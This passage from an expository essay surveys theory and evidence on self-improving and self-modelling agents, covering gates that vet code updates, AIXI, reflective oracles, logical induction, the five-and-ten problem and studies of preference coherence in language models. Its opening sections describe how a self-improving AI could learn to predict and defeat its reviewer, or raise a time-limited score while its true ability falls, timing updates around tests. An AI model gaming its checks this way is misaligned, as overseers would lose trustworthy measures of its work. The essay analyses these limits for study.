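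The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always finishes, q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as not all programs score the same. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof also constructs a specific program that defeats the gate. An ordinary update is unlikely to contain a copy of its reviewer, but an AI that learns from past rejections could learn to predict the reviewer's decisions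 and exploit them in a similar way.

Asking the search for only one improvement when at least one is available doesn't help. Theorem 2 concerns a search procedure that can read the proposal generator's code. Suppose the generator proposes one new program, q, and otherwise repeats p. Program q runs the search, then outputs 0 if the search chose q and 1 if it didn't. Choosing q therefore makes it worthless, but if the search returns p instead, q is an improvement that the search should have returned.

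Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always finishes, and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. An ordinary program could then try every sequence of tosses, calculate the exact chance that the gate accepts, and accept whenever that chance is at least a half. That program would always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder for an opponent to construct, but the gate still fails on some program. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since its decisions no longer come from a computable procedure, and they don't show that the person would decide correctly.

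These results rule out a gate that guarantees both accepting every good change and rejecting every bad one, but they don't rule out self-improving agents. Either guarantee is easy to provide alone, by accepting every change or by rejecting every change. A self-improving system may also never encounter a program that its gate can't judge correctly.

A more useful compromise is to accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that can rewrite all its own code, works this way. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change. But Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, any such rule misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new program is better than the current one may require proving that the current one will run forever without producing an answer, and no sound proof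 system can prove this in every case where it is true.

### What time limits restore, and what they hide

Theorem 3 shows that a search can have both guarantees if the developer limits how long each program may run, how many proposals the search may consider and how long each proposal may take to generate. The search runs every proposal up to the time limit and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. The trick behind the earlier proofs fails here because a program that tried to run the whole search inside itself would run out of time and score 0. Lean has checked Theorems 1 to 3.

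But the guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise this score while the true score falls. Suppose a program can do ten tasks correctly but takes longer than the limit on each. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task but makes it fail at another that it used to do correctly but slowly.

| Updates accepted | Right within the limit (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
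|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every update by its own measure, but the final program can do only half the tasks. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Whether this is a real loss depends on how useful slow answers are. If a controller has ten seconds to stop an overflow, an answer that takes an hour is useless, and the measured score is the one that matters. For a system that looks for new drugs, losing the slow answers could be serious.

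Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for each update and occasionally retesting the program with a much longer one, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how far the true score could fall between these longer tests if the system proposing the updates learned when to expect a test.

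## Testing self-prediction: agents that model themselves

The program that defeated the gate ran its own reviewer and then made the verdict wrong. An agent can do the same to a prediction of its own behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot has a module that predicts whether it will turn left or right at the next junction, and the robot reads the prediction and turns the other way. Neither prediction can be correct, so a better module wouldn't help. *Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will look at the map and build a different route.

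A probability can sometimes be correct when no definite answer can. Suppose the module reports the probability that the robot will turn left, and the robot turns right if this is above 50 per cent and left if it is below. Any report above 50 per cent is wrong because the robot will certainly turn right, and any report below 50 per cent is wrong because it will certainly turn left. A report of exactly 50 per cent is correct if the robot responds to it by tossing a fair coin. If the robot always responds to that report by turning left, no probability is correct.

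The contradiction arises only if the module must always give a definite, correct answer and the robot can read that answer before acting and do the opposite. There is no contradiction if the robot learns of the prediction after it has turned.

### Why AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, assumes that some unknown program produces its observations and rewards. It considers every such program and gives shorter ones more weight, about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and isn't part of it.

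AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so no computer could run it exactly. Its hypotheses therefore don't include any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

Having only false hypotheses does limited damage to a reasoner's predictions. If the reasoner gives one hypothesis a starting probability of 1/1,024, its total prediction error, measured in bits, will exceed that hypothesis's error by at most 10. But its beliefs may swing between false hypotheses forever, and its probabilities may not match how often events happen. The known guarantees about AIXI's actions also assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

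Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct fix. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions as data to explain, so a single program can account for both what it does and what it sees. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail but hadn't proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, back to it. For some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action.

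The trouble comes from programs that stop producing output, which can make the agent's probabilities for seeing 0 and seeing 1 add up to less than 1. Suppose the agent gives the correct observation a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, with 0.3 left over for seeing nothing more. Dividing both figures by their sum, 0.7, raises the correct one to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that an agent that rescales its probabilities this way eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment of this kind, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that rescaling also works when the environment involves chance.

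The proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce a misleading sequence of actions, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in practice. Their result shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, which is a weaker objection than showing that it fails, as others had assumed it does.

### Matching pennies and the grain of truth

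Agents that predict each other can have the same problem as the contrary robot. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player expects heads, it shows heads, but a second player that foresees this shows tails. If each player is a program that simulates the other before choosing, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

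Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its strategy alone. In matching pennies, this means both players toss fair coins. But this definition doesn't explain how players who start out uncertain about each other would come to play an equilibrium. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, provided that each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

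The condition is hard to meet because the players' actions depend on their beliefs. An analyst has to find a class of strategies that contains the players' best responses when they are uncertain which strategy in the class the others are using.

Some small classes of strategies contain the best response to uncertainty over the class. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose every strategy is either to cooperate until some round and defect from then on, or to defect forever once the opponent defects. A player that expects its opponent to start defecting in a certain round may do best by starting one round earlier, which is another strategy in the class. But these players can't consider that an opponent might forgive a defection. The class of all computable strategies is much richer, but it doesn't contain the best response to uncertainty over itself, for much the same reason that AIXI isn't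 computable.

Several results suggested that no rich class would work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe two of them. John Nachbar proved that in repeated games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class contains simple variations on its own strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
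- For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered the effect of adding a small random amount to each payoff. A rational player tosses a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. Random changes to the payoffs almost never leave an exact tie, so the players don't randomise. If they could predict each other's deterministic moves, one of them would exploit the other, so they either fail to learn or fail to act on what they have learned.

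If these results covered every design, they would rule out groups of agents that choose rationally and learn to predict one another.

### How a reflective oracle works

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round the problem in 2015 with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. Given a program, its input, one of its possible outputs and a number p, the oracle answers yes if the program's probability of producing that output is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

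Suppose the contrary robot asks the oracle whether it is more than 50 per cent likely to turn left, then turns right if the answer is yes and left if it is no.

1. If its probability of turning left were above 50 per cent, the oracle would always answer yes. The robot would always turn right, so the probability would be 0.
2. If the probability were below 50 per cent, the oracle would always answer no. The robot would always turn left, so the probability would be 1.
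3. The probability must therefore be exactly 50 per cent, which allows the oracle to randomise. It answers yes half the time, and the robot turns left half the time.

Programs can use the oracle to estimate a probability by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth. But no number of questions is sure to reveal the exact probability, because the oracle may answer at random when asked about that exact value. This uncertainty prevents programs from contradicting the oracle. If a program might run forever without output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, which avoids the gap that causes trouble for joint AIXI.

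Other oracles in the theory of computation form a hierarchy. *Embedded Agency* explains that machines at one level can answer questions about machines at lower levels, but never about machines at their own level. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use it because it can randomise its answers.

No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of estimates that approach the right answer, although nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is. For example, a program can predict whether another program will ever stop by guessing "never" and changing its guess if the other program stops. The guess is eventually right, but while the other program is still running, nobody knows whether the guess will change. Calculating pi to a hundred decimal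 places is easier because a program can detect when it has finished.

### What agents with a shared oracle can learn

Wyeth and colleagues study the class of strategies that programs can follow when they share a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and a best response to any reasonable set of beliefs about the class, so it solves the grain of truth problem.

In a repeated game with known rules, players with suitable beliefs over this class learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care almost entirely about the current round, they eventually play much as if they were tossing fair coins. This is surprising because a player that maximises expected reward never needs to randomise, since it can choose between equally good options by any rule. But the deterministic best responses may not belong to the class, and the best responses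 that do belong let the oracle break ties.

A further result covers games in which the players don't know the rules or, at first, even that other players exist. A player who simply maximises expected reward may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous and never find out otherwise. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. For any margin above zero, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of the best response approaches 1 over time. These strategies are limit-computable too.

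The class avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property on his list. It contains a strategy that goes through all the programs in order, one per round, and takes the action that the oracle reports as less likely for that program. Every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take. Foster and Young's argument fails because arbitrary changes to the payoffs would produce a game that the players don't consider, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. This is a good answer to a mathematical objection, but physical machines have no oracle to make their options exactly equal in value.

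Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. It isn't clear why agents built separately by two companies would resolve such questions in the same way. The assumption makes more sense for one agent that uses an oracle to model itself, and perhaps for parts of a single system. Agents with an oracle also have unlimited computing power, so they have little use for faster code. Wyeth and Hutter consider this unlimited power a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would approach improving itself.

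### Choosing by predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own future behaviour. It predicts what it will do later and chooses the best next action given that prediction, rather than planning all its actions. Suppose it can take $5 now or enter a room where pressing a green button pays $10 and pressing a red one pays nothing. A planner would value the room at $10. If Self-AIXI assigns a 60 per cent probability to pressing green, it values the room at $6 and goes in. At 40 per cent, it values the room at $4 and takes the $5, even though it would press green if it went in.

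The original argument that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as a planner assumes that its actual strategy is among those it considers possible for itself. Catt and colleagues didn't provide a class of strategies for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. The argument also needs a condition on how the agent would behave in situations it normally avoids, and nobody has shown that any class meets it. These situations may matter because an agent that always takes the $5 never finds out what it would do in the room. It might go on underestimating itself, as Dean did when he stayed up late because he didn't expect to work hard the next day.

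*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so its own actions can be evidence of what similar agents will do.

For example, suppose an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against what may be a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent is 90 per cent confident that the other will make the same choice, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. It should cooperate whenever this confidence is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the rest of the world would always defect.

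The agents don't need to be told that they resemble each other because, like AIXI, they give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes only slightly more, whereas describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth end up playing approximately what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. The researchers again use reflective oracles to give agents a grain of truth when their hypotheses include every computable universe.

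These agents use a form of evidential decision theory, which gives them a reason to change their decision rule before they face a counterfactual mugging. A design may therefore pass the self-prediction test and still fail the decision-rule test.

### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Real machines have limited time to think, so they can't have the perfectly coherent beliefs of these idealised agents. In probability theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This is a fact of mathematics, so it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated it.

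*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker requirement that a computer can meet. It treats the reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day, and traders buy and sell at them. Avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all of mathematics, so the requirement covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out efficiently. No such trader may make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

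For example, suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stays at 20 cents as n increases. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells one share a day makes 10 cents a day on average. To avoid these losses, the reasoner has to bring the price down to about 10 cents, unless it finds an efficient way to predict the digits.

Suppose that exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. If the seven prices in each group add up to $3.50, a trader can sell one share of each and make 50 cents per group. The reasoner therefore learns to make the prices add up to about $3 before it knows which statements are true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that a trader could profit from any efficiently recognisable pattern that the prices did not reflect, so the reasoner has to learn all such patterns.

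One of these patterns is the reasoner's own behaviour. Suppose someone asks it every day whether its own price for a certain statement that day is between 60 and 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to answer correctly and with near certainty, except when the price is within a small margin of 60 or 70 cents, and that this margin shrinks over time.

This margin lets the reasoner handle the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price stayed well below 50 cents, the statement would be true every day and a trader could profit by buying, and if it stayed well above, a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, and the reasoner can't reliably tell which side of 50 it is on. Unlike MIRI's 2013 theory, logical induction comes with an algorithm for calculating such probabilities.

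The reasoner can also make useful predictions about questions it can't settle. If a program never stops but nobody can prove this, the reasoner never becomes certain that it will run forever. But it learns to give almost no probability to the program stopping within any time limit that a computer can calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses computing time inefficiently, its guarantees concern only the long run, and it doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about. They also prove that changing a reasoner's prices, which represent its beliefs, on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the requirement. So although logical induction shows that a limited reasoner can know itself well, an analyst can't use a finite record of an AI system's beliefs to rule the system out for violating the requirement.

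### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent can know exactly what it will do and still choose badly, because choosing involves considering actions it won't take. The five-and-ten problem shows that this can happen even without the division by zero that agents using conditional probabilities can encounter. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

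*Embedded Agency* explains why the agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
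4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. But one of the statements it proved is true only because the agent won't take the $10, and the agent mistakenly uses that statement to judge what the $10 is worth.

Another version of the agent searches for a proof of what both actions would lead to, shortest first, and takes the action with the better outcome in the first proof it finds. In a simple world, the sensible proof is short and the agent takes the $10. In a world that is harder to predict, the sensible proof gets longer but the misleading one doesn't, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

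Making the agent uncertain about its own actions doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a robot nearly always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to end badly, because going that way would mean its circuits were damaged. If that is why it goes left, its choice doesn't depend on where the paths lead.

The robot could learn more by occasionally taking an unexpected path at random. But an action taken once at random can have different consequences from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The agent might get away with a single random theft because the interviewer didn't predict it, but it would not get the job if its policy was to steal. If it learned only from its random thefts, it would conclude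 that stealing is profitable.

The five-and-ten problem rules out specific ways of choosing, such as acting on the first proof found. Demski and Garrabrant say they aren't worried that intelligent machines will take the $5. People who know they will take the $10 have no trouble taking it. The problem shows that researchers lack a good formal account of how an agent that understands itself should think about the options it will reject.

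### Whether a self-improving agent needs a description of itself

An agent that rewrites its own code needs some knowledge of that code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about how much. They consider systems that can write anything they like in any part of their own code, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do so afterwards. The theorem has two hypotheses:

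- **Self-containment:** the system doesn't get any of its own code from outside.
- **Directedness:** the system itself computes each change, from its current code and any outside information, such as a reward.

According to the theorem, every finite system of this kind contains a description of its working parts and a mechanism that expands the description into the full code. The proof starts with a request that the system change nothing. The new code must then match the old exactly, so the system must be able to produce all of its own code. It can't store an exact copy alongside its other parts, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program, so it must store something more compact and expand it. Programs that print their own code work this way, using a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with the template.

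A system doesn't need such a description if an operator supplies its code or if its code changes by random mutation. Rewards from outside don't remove the need for one, because the system still has to work out what code to write.

The theorem excludes fewer designs than it seems to. The first step of the proof assumes that the system writes out each new version in full, but a program that edits a file in place can change one line and leave the others alone, even if it couldn't reproduce them. The first hypothesis also leaves out the most obvious way for an AI system to improve itself, which is to read its code and parameters from a disk. Zhang and colleagues argue from the architecture of current language models and from experiments that these models lack complete self-knowledge, but they acknowledge that this doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

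An agent with a full description of its own code still couldn't foresee everything it will do. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates itself, but only for a fixed number of steps. If the contrary robot tried to predict its next turn this way, the simulated robot would start by simulating another robot, and the steps would run out before the simulated robot reached the junction.

### When self-reference forces an agent to randomise

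Because of self-reference, no module can always correctly predict the exact action an agent will take if the agent can read the prediction and do the opposite. For the same reason, no computable agent can have perfectly coherent beliefs about all of mathematics. Designs with slightly weaker requirements avoid these contradictions. The module can predict probabilities if the agent randomises, and the computable agent's beliefs can become coherent gradually.

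An agent whose behaviour changes smoothly with its predictions can predict itself without randomising. Suppose an assistant forecasts how many minutes a task will take and works faster when the forecast is longer, so that a forecast of f minutes makes the task take 90 − f/2 minutes. A forecast of 80 minutes makes it take 50, and a forecast of 40 makes it take 70. But a forecast of 60 makes it take 60, so the assistant can read that forecast and still fulfil it. The contrary robot has no prediction that comes true in this way because its behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other at 50 per cent. Before concluding that a design can't predict itself, an analyst should check whether its behaviour has such a jump and, if so, whether the design needs an exact prediction at that point.

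## Checking whether training produces coherent agents

Incoherence may lead an agent to make choices that leave it worse off, but an incoherent design disappears only if some process removes it. Training might adjust a system until it stops making such choices, competition might drive out systems that lose money, or an agent might notice that its preferences conflict and change them. Most of the evidence on whether any of this happens comes from large language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to be useful assistants.

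### What could remove incoherence

Training removes only behavior that lowers the reward. Suppose a developer rewards a shopping assistant for each conversation separately. The assistant could choose tea over coffee in one conversation, coffee over cocoa in another and cocoa over tea in a third without losing any reward, because the training doesn't compare answers across conversations.

The training data may even work against coherence. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, then from feedback from many people who may judge the same comparison differently.

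*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and almost none of the possible systems that work this way steadily pursue one fixed objective. This shows that an optimiser is unlikely to arise by accident, but training doesn't pick systems at random. For example, it produces many systems that can translate French, even though almost none of the possible systems can.

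Competition may fail to make models coherent for a different reason. Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that if a model manages someone's money and its choices form a cycle, a counterparty can take the client's wealth through a money pump. But the client bears the loss, so the model loses business only if the client notices, blames the model and finds a better one. A model that is cheaper or more useful in other ways could keep its customers despite such losses.

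An agent can fix inconsistent preferences by reflecting on them, even if no one exploits it, but only if it can change itself. A language model that notices an inconsistency during a conversation usually can't alter its own parameters, so it starts the next conversation with the same preferences.

### Coherence that grows with scale

The best-known evidence that training produces coherence comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get a probability for each choice.

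To see whether one ranking could explain the answers, the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own average and spread. For example, if outcome X has an average of 1, outcome Y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the curves predict that the model will choose X over Y 84 per cent of the time. The larger the language model, the better these fitted utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce cycles in 25 per cent of groups.

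Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. The researchers could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. This suggests that the model represents the ranking internally, although it doesn't prove that the model uses this information to choose.

The trend supports Grace's claim that there is some pressure towards coherence, but it doesn't show what causes it. Larger models know more and make fewer mistakes of most kinds, so they might become more consistent even if nothing penalises inconsistency itself. A low rate of cycles also doesn't make a model safe from exploitation, because a money pump needs only one cycle. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so a rate of one in a thousand would still leave about 20,700 cycles.

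The evidence on Completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive the models were and treated greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. If it splits its answers evenly between two outcomes, that could mean either that it has a gap or that it is indifferent.

Another of their results counts against coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and this pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 plus 0.1 times the number of months of delay. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which it values at about $958. But it prefers $1,150 in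 14 months, worth about $479 to it, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth about $455. After a year, it will prefer the $1,000 instead. A model could therefore become more consistent at any one moment and still be inconsistent over time.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues looked for inconsistencies that a single noisy ranking can't explain. They asked seven models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

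Suppose a model chooses X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every item, it must choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models' choices fell short of this standard by more than chance could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Significant violations remained in all of them when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

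The statistical test doesn't rule out the method in *Utility Engineering*, because that method allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, and unequal noise can produce the same kind of shortfall. But unequal noise can't produce a stable cycle like the one in the car dilemma, because under that method the option with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

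A preferential gap could also cause a shortfall. An agent with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album might always choose the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, but split its choices evenly between the album and either version of the egg. If the agent had one ranking and its choices were equally noisy, an even split between the album and the egg alone would mean that it always chose the egg plus a dollar over the album. Some apparent inconsistency in language models might therefore be incomplete preferences.

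Chawla and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which a model contains several consistent rankings and each reply draws on one of them. The combined choices can then form a cycle for the same reason that majority votes on Bales's company board could. Several rankings often predicted new choices better than one did, but the number needed varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about five for the car dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, but about three for the jokes.

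These rankings can reflect patchy knowledge rather than competing values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations also took nearly five rankings, even though only one ranking is correct. Whatever the cause, an exploiter who deals with such a model over many conversations may be able to run a money pump even if every reply fits some consistent ranking.

### How the question changes the verdict

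Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. The researchers scored six properties from 0 to 1.

| Property | What a perfect score requires | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always names an option on the menu | 0.758 and 1.000 |
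| Transitivity | Its choices among three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.857 and 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Reflexivity | It chooses equally often between identical portfolios labelled A and B | 0.000 and 0.836 |
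| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the other two | 0.122 and 0.920 |

Some of these names are misleading for anyone checking the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A model can get a perfect score for completeness here and still have preferential gaps, because it only has to name one of the options. The last property also differs from the Independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

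The low scores for reflexivity show that many models favour a label or position. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, and the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders to remove it before scoring transitivity. But a client who asks only once gets an answer that includes the bias, so the order could decide the choice between two nearly equal portfolios. Irrelevant options can also have a large effect, since a score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds between the original two portfolios.

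Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched their targets. Training can therefore produce a specific, consistent preference when developers aim for one. Proposals to make agents neutral about shutdown rely on this. The result doesn't show that coherence will appear when developers are training for something else.

Models look less coherent when researchers ask for prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a customer and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked how much the customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another.

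Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $350, and up to $500 for one listed at $480. The traveller would gain $50 from the cheaper flight and $20 from the more expensive one, so the more expensive flight's price would have to fall by $30 to make them equally attractive. If the model answers that this price could rise by $10 before the flights became equally attractive, that answer favours the more expensive flight, even though the first two answers favour the cheaper one.

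Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. No model's average answers fitted a single set of dollar values. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. A model's answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the customer, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. It also measures how consistently a model estimates someone else's preferences, so it is more relevant to judging an AI as a shopping assistant than to judging whether it has coherent goals of its own.

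*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Steering a model towards an emotion modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering reduced it further. Emotional prompts could also change the models' preferences. For example, models refused every gamble when a prompt told them to feel mild fear.

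An analyst should test a system under the conditions in which people will use it. If a shopping agent will reason at length and compare prices, its instant answers to "A or B" questions are poor evidence of whether anyone could exploit it. The analyst should also vary the wording and context, since a model that answers consistently within one prompt may answer differently in another.

### Rankings that don't motivate

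A model can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers first used forced choices to estimate how each model ranked policies, and how it ranked saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities and of different animal species. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model and subject.

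The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In each pair of entries, one was tied to an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other to an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was tied to.

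Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have written better, since entries written after a direct request for more effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations.

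The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, in which case a utility maximiser would have had no reason to work harder for the sponsor's promise. But when the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no cause attached, so an imaginary consequence could affect their work. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose. The models may therefore have learned to respond to harmful content without learning to pursue whatever they rank highly.

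Mazeika and colleagues found a closer link between rankings and behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. But the models were still only stating choices. A forecast that AI will seek resources requires evidence that its preferences affect how it works, and Zhou and Ackerman's test comes closer to providing such evidence.

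### Inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" for something other than inconsistent preferences. They ask how much of a model's error comes from giving different answers on different attempts, and how much comes from being wrong in the same way each time. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 10 the other half has an average answer of 8. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 0.5.

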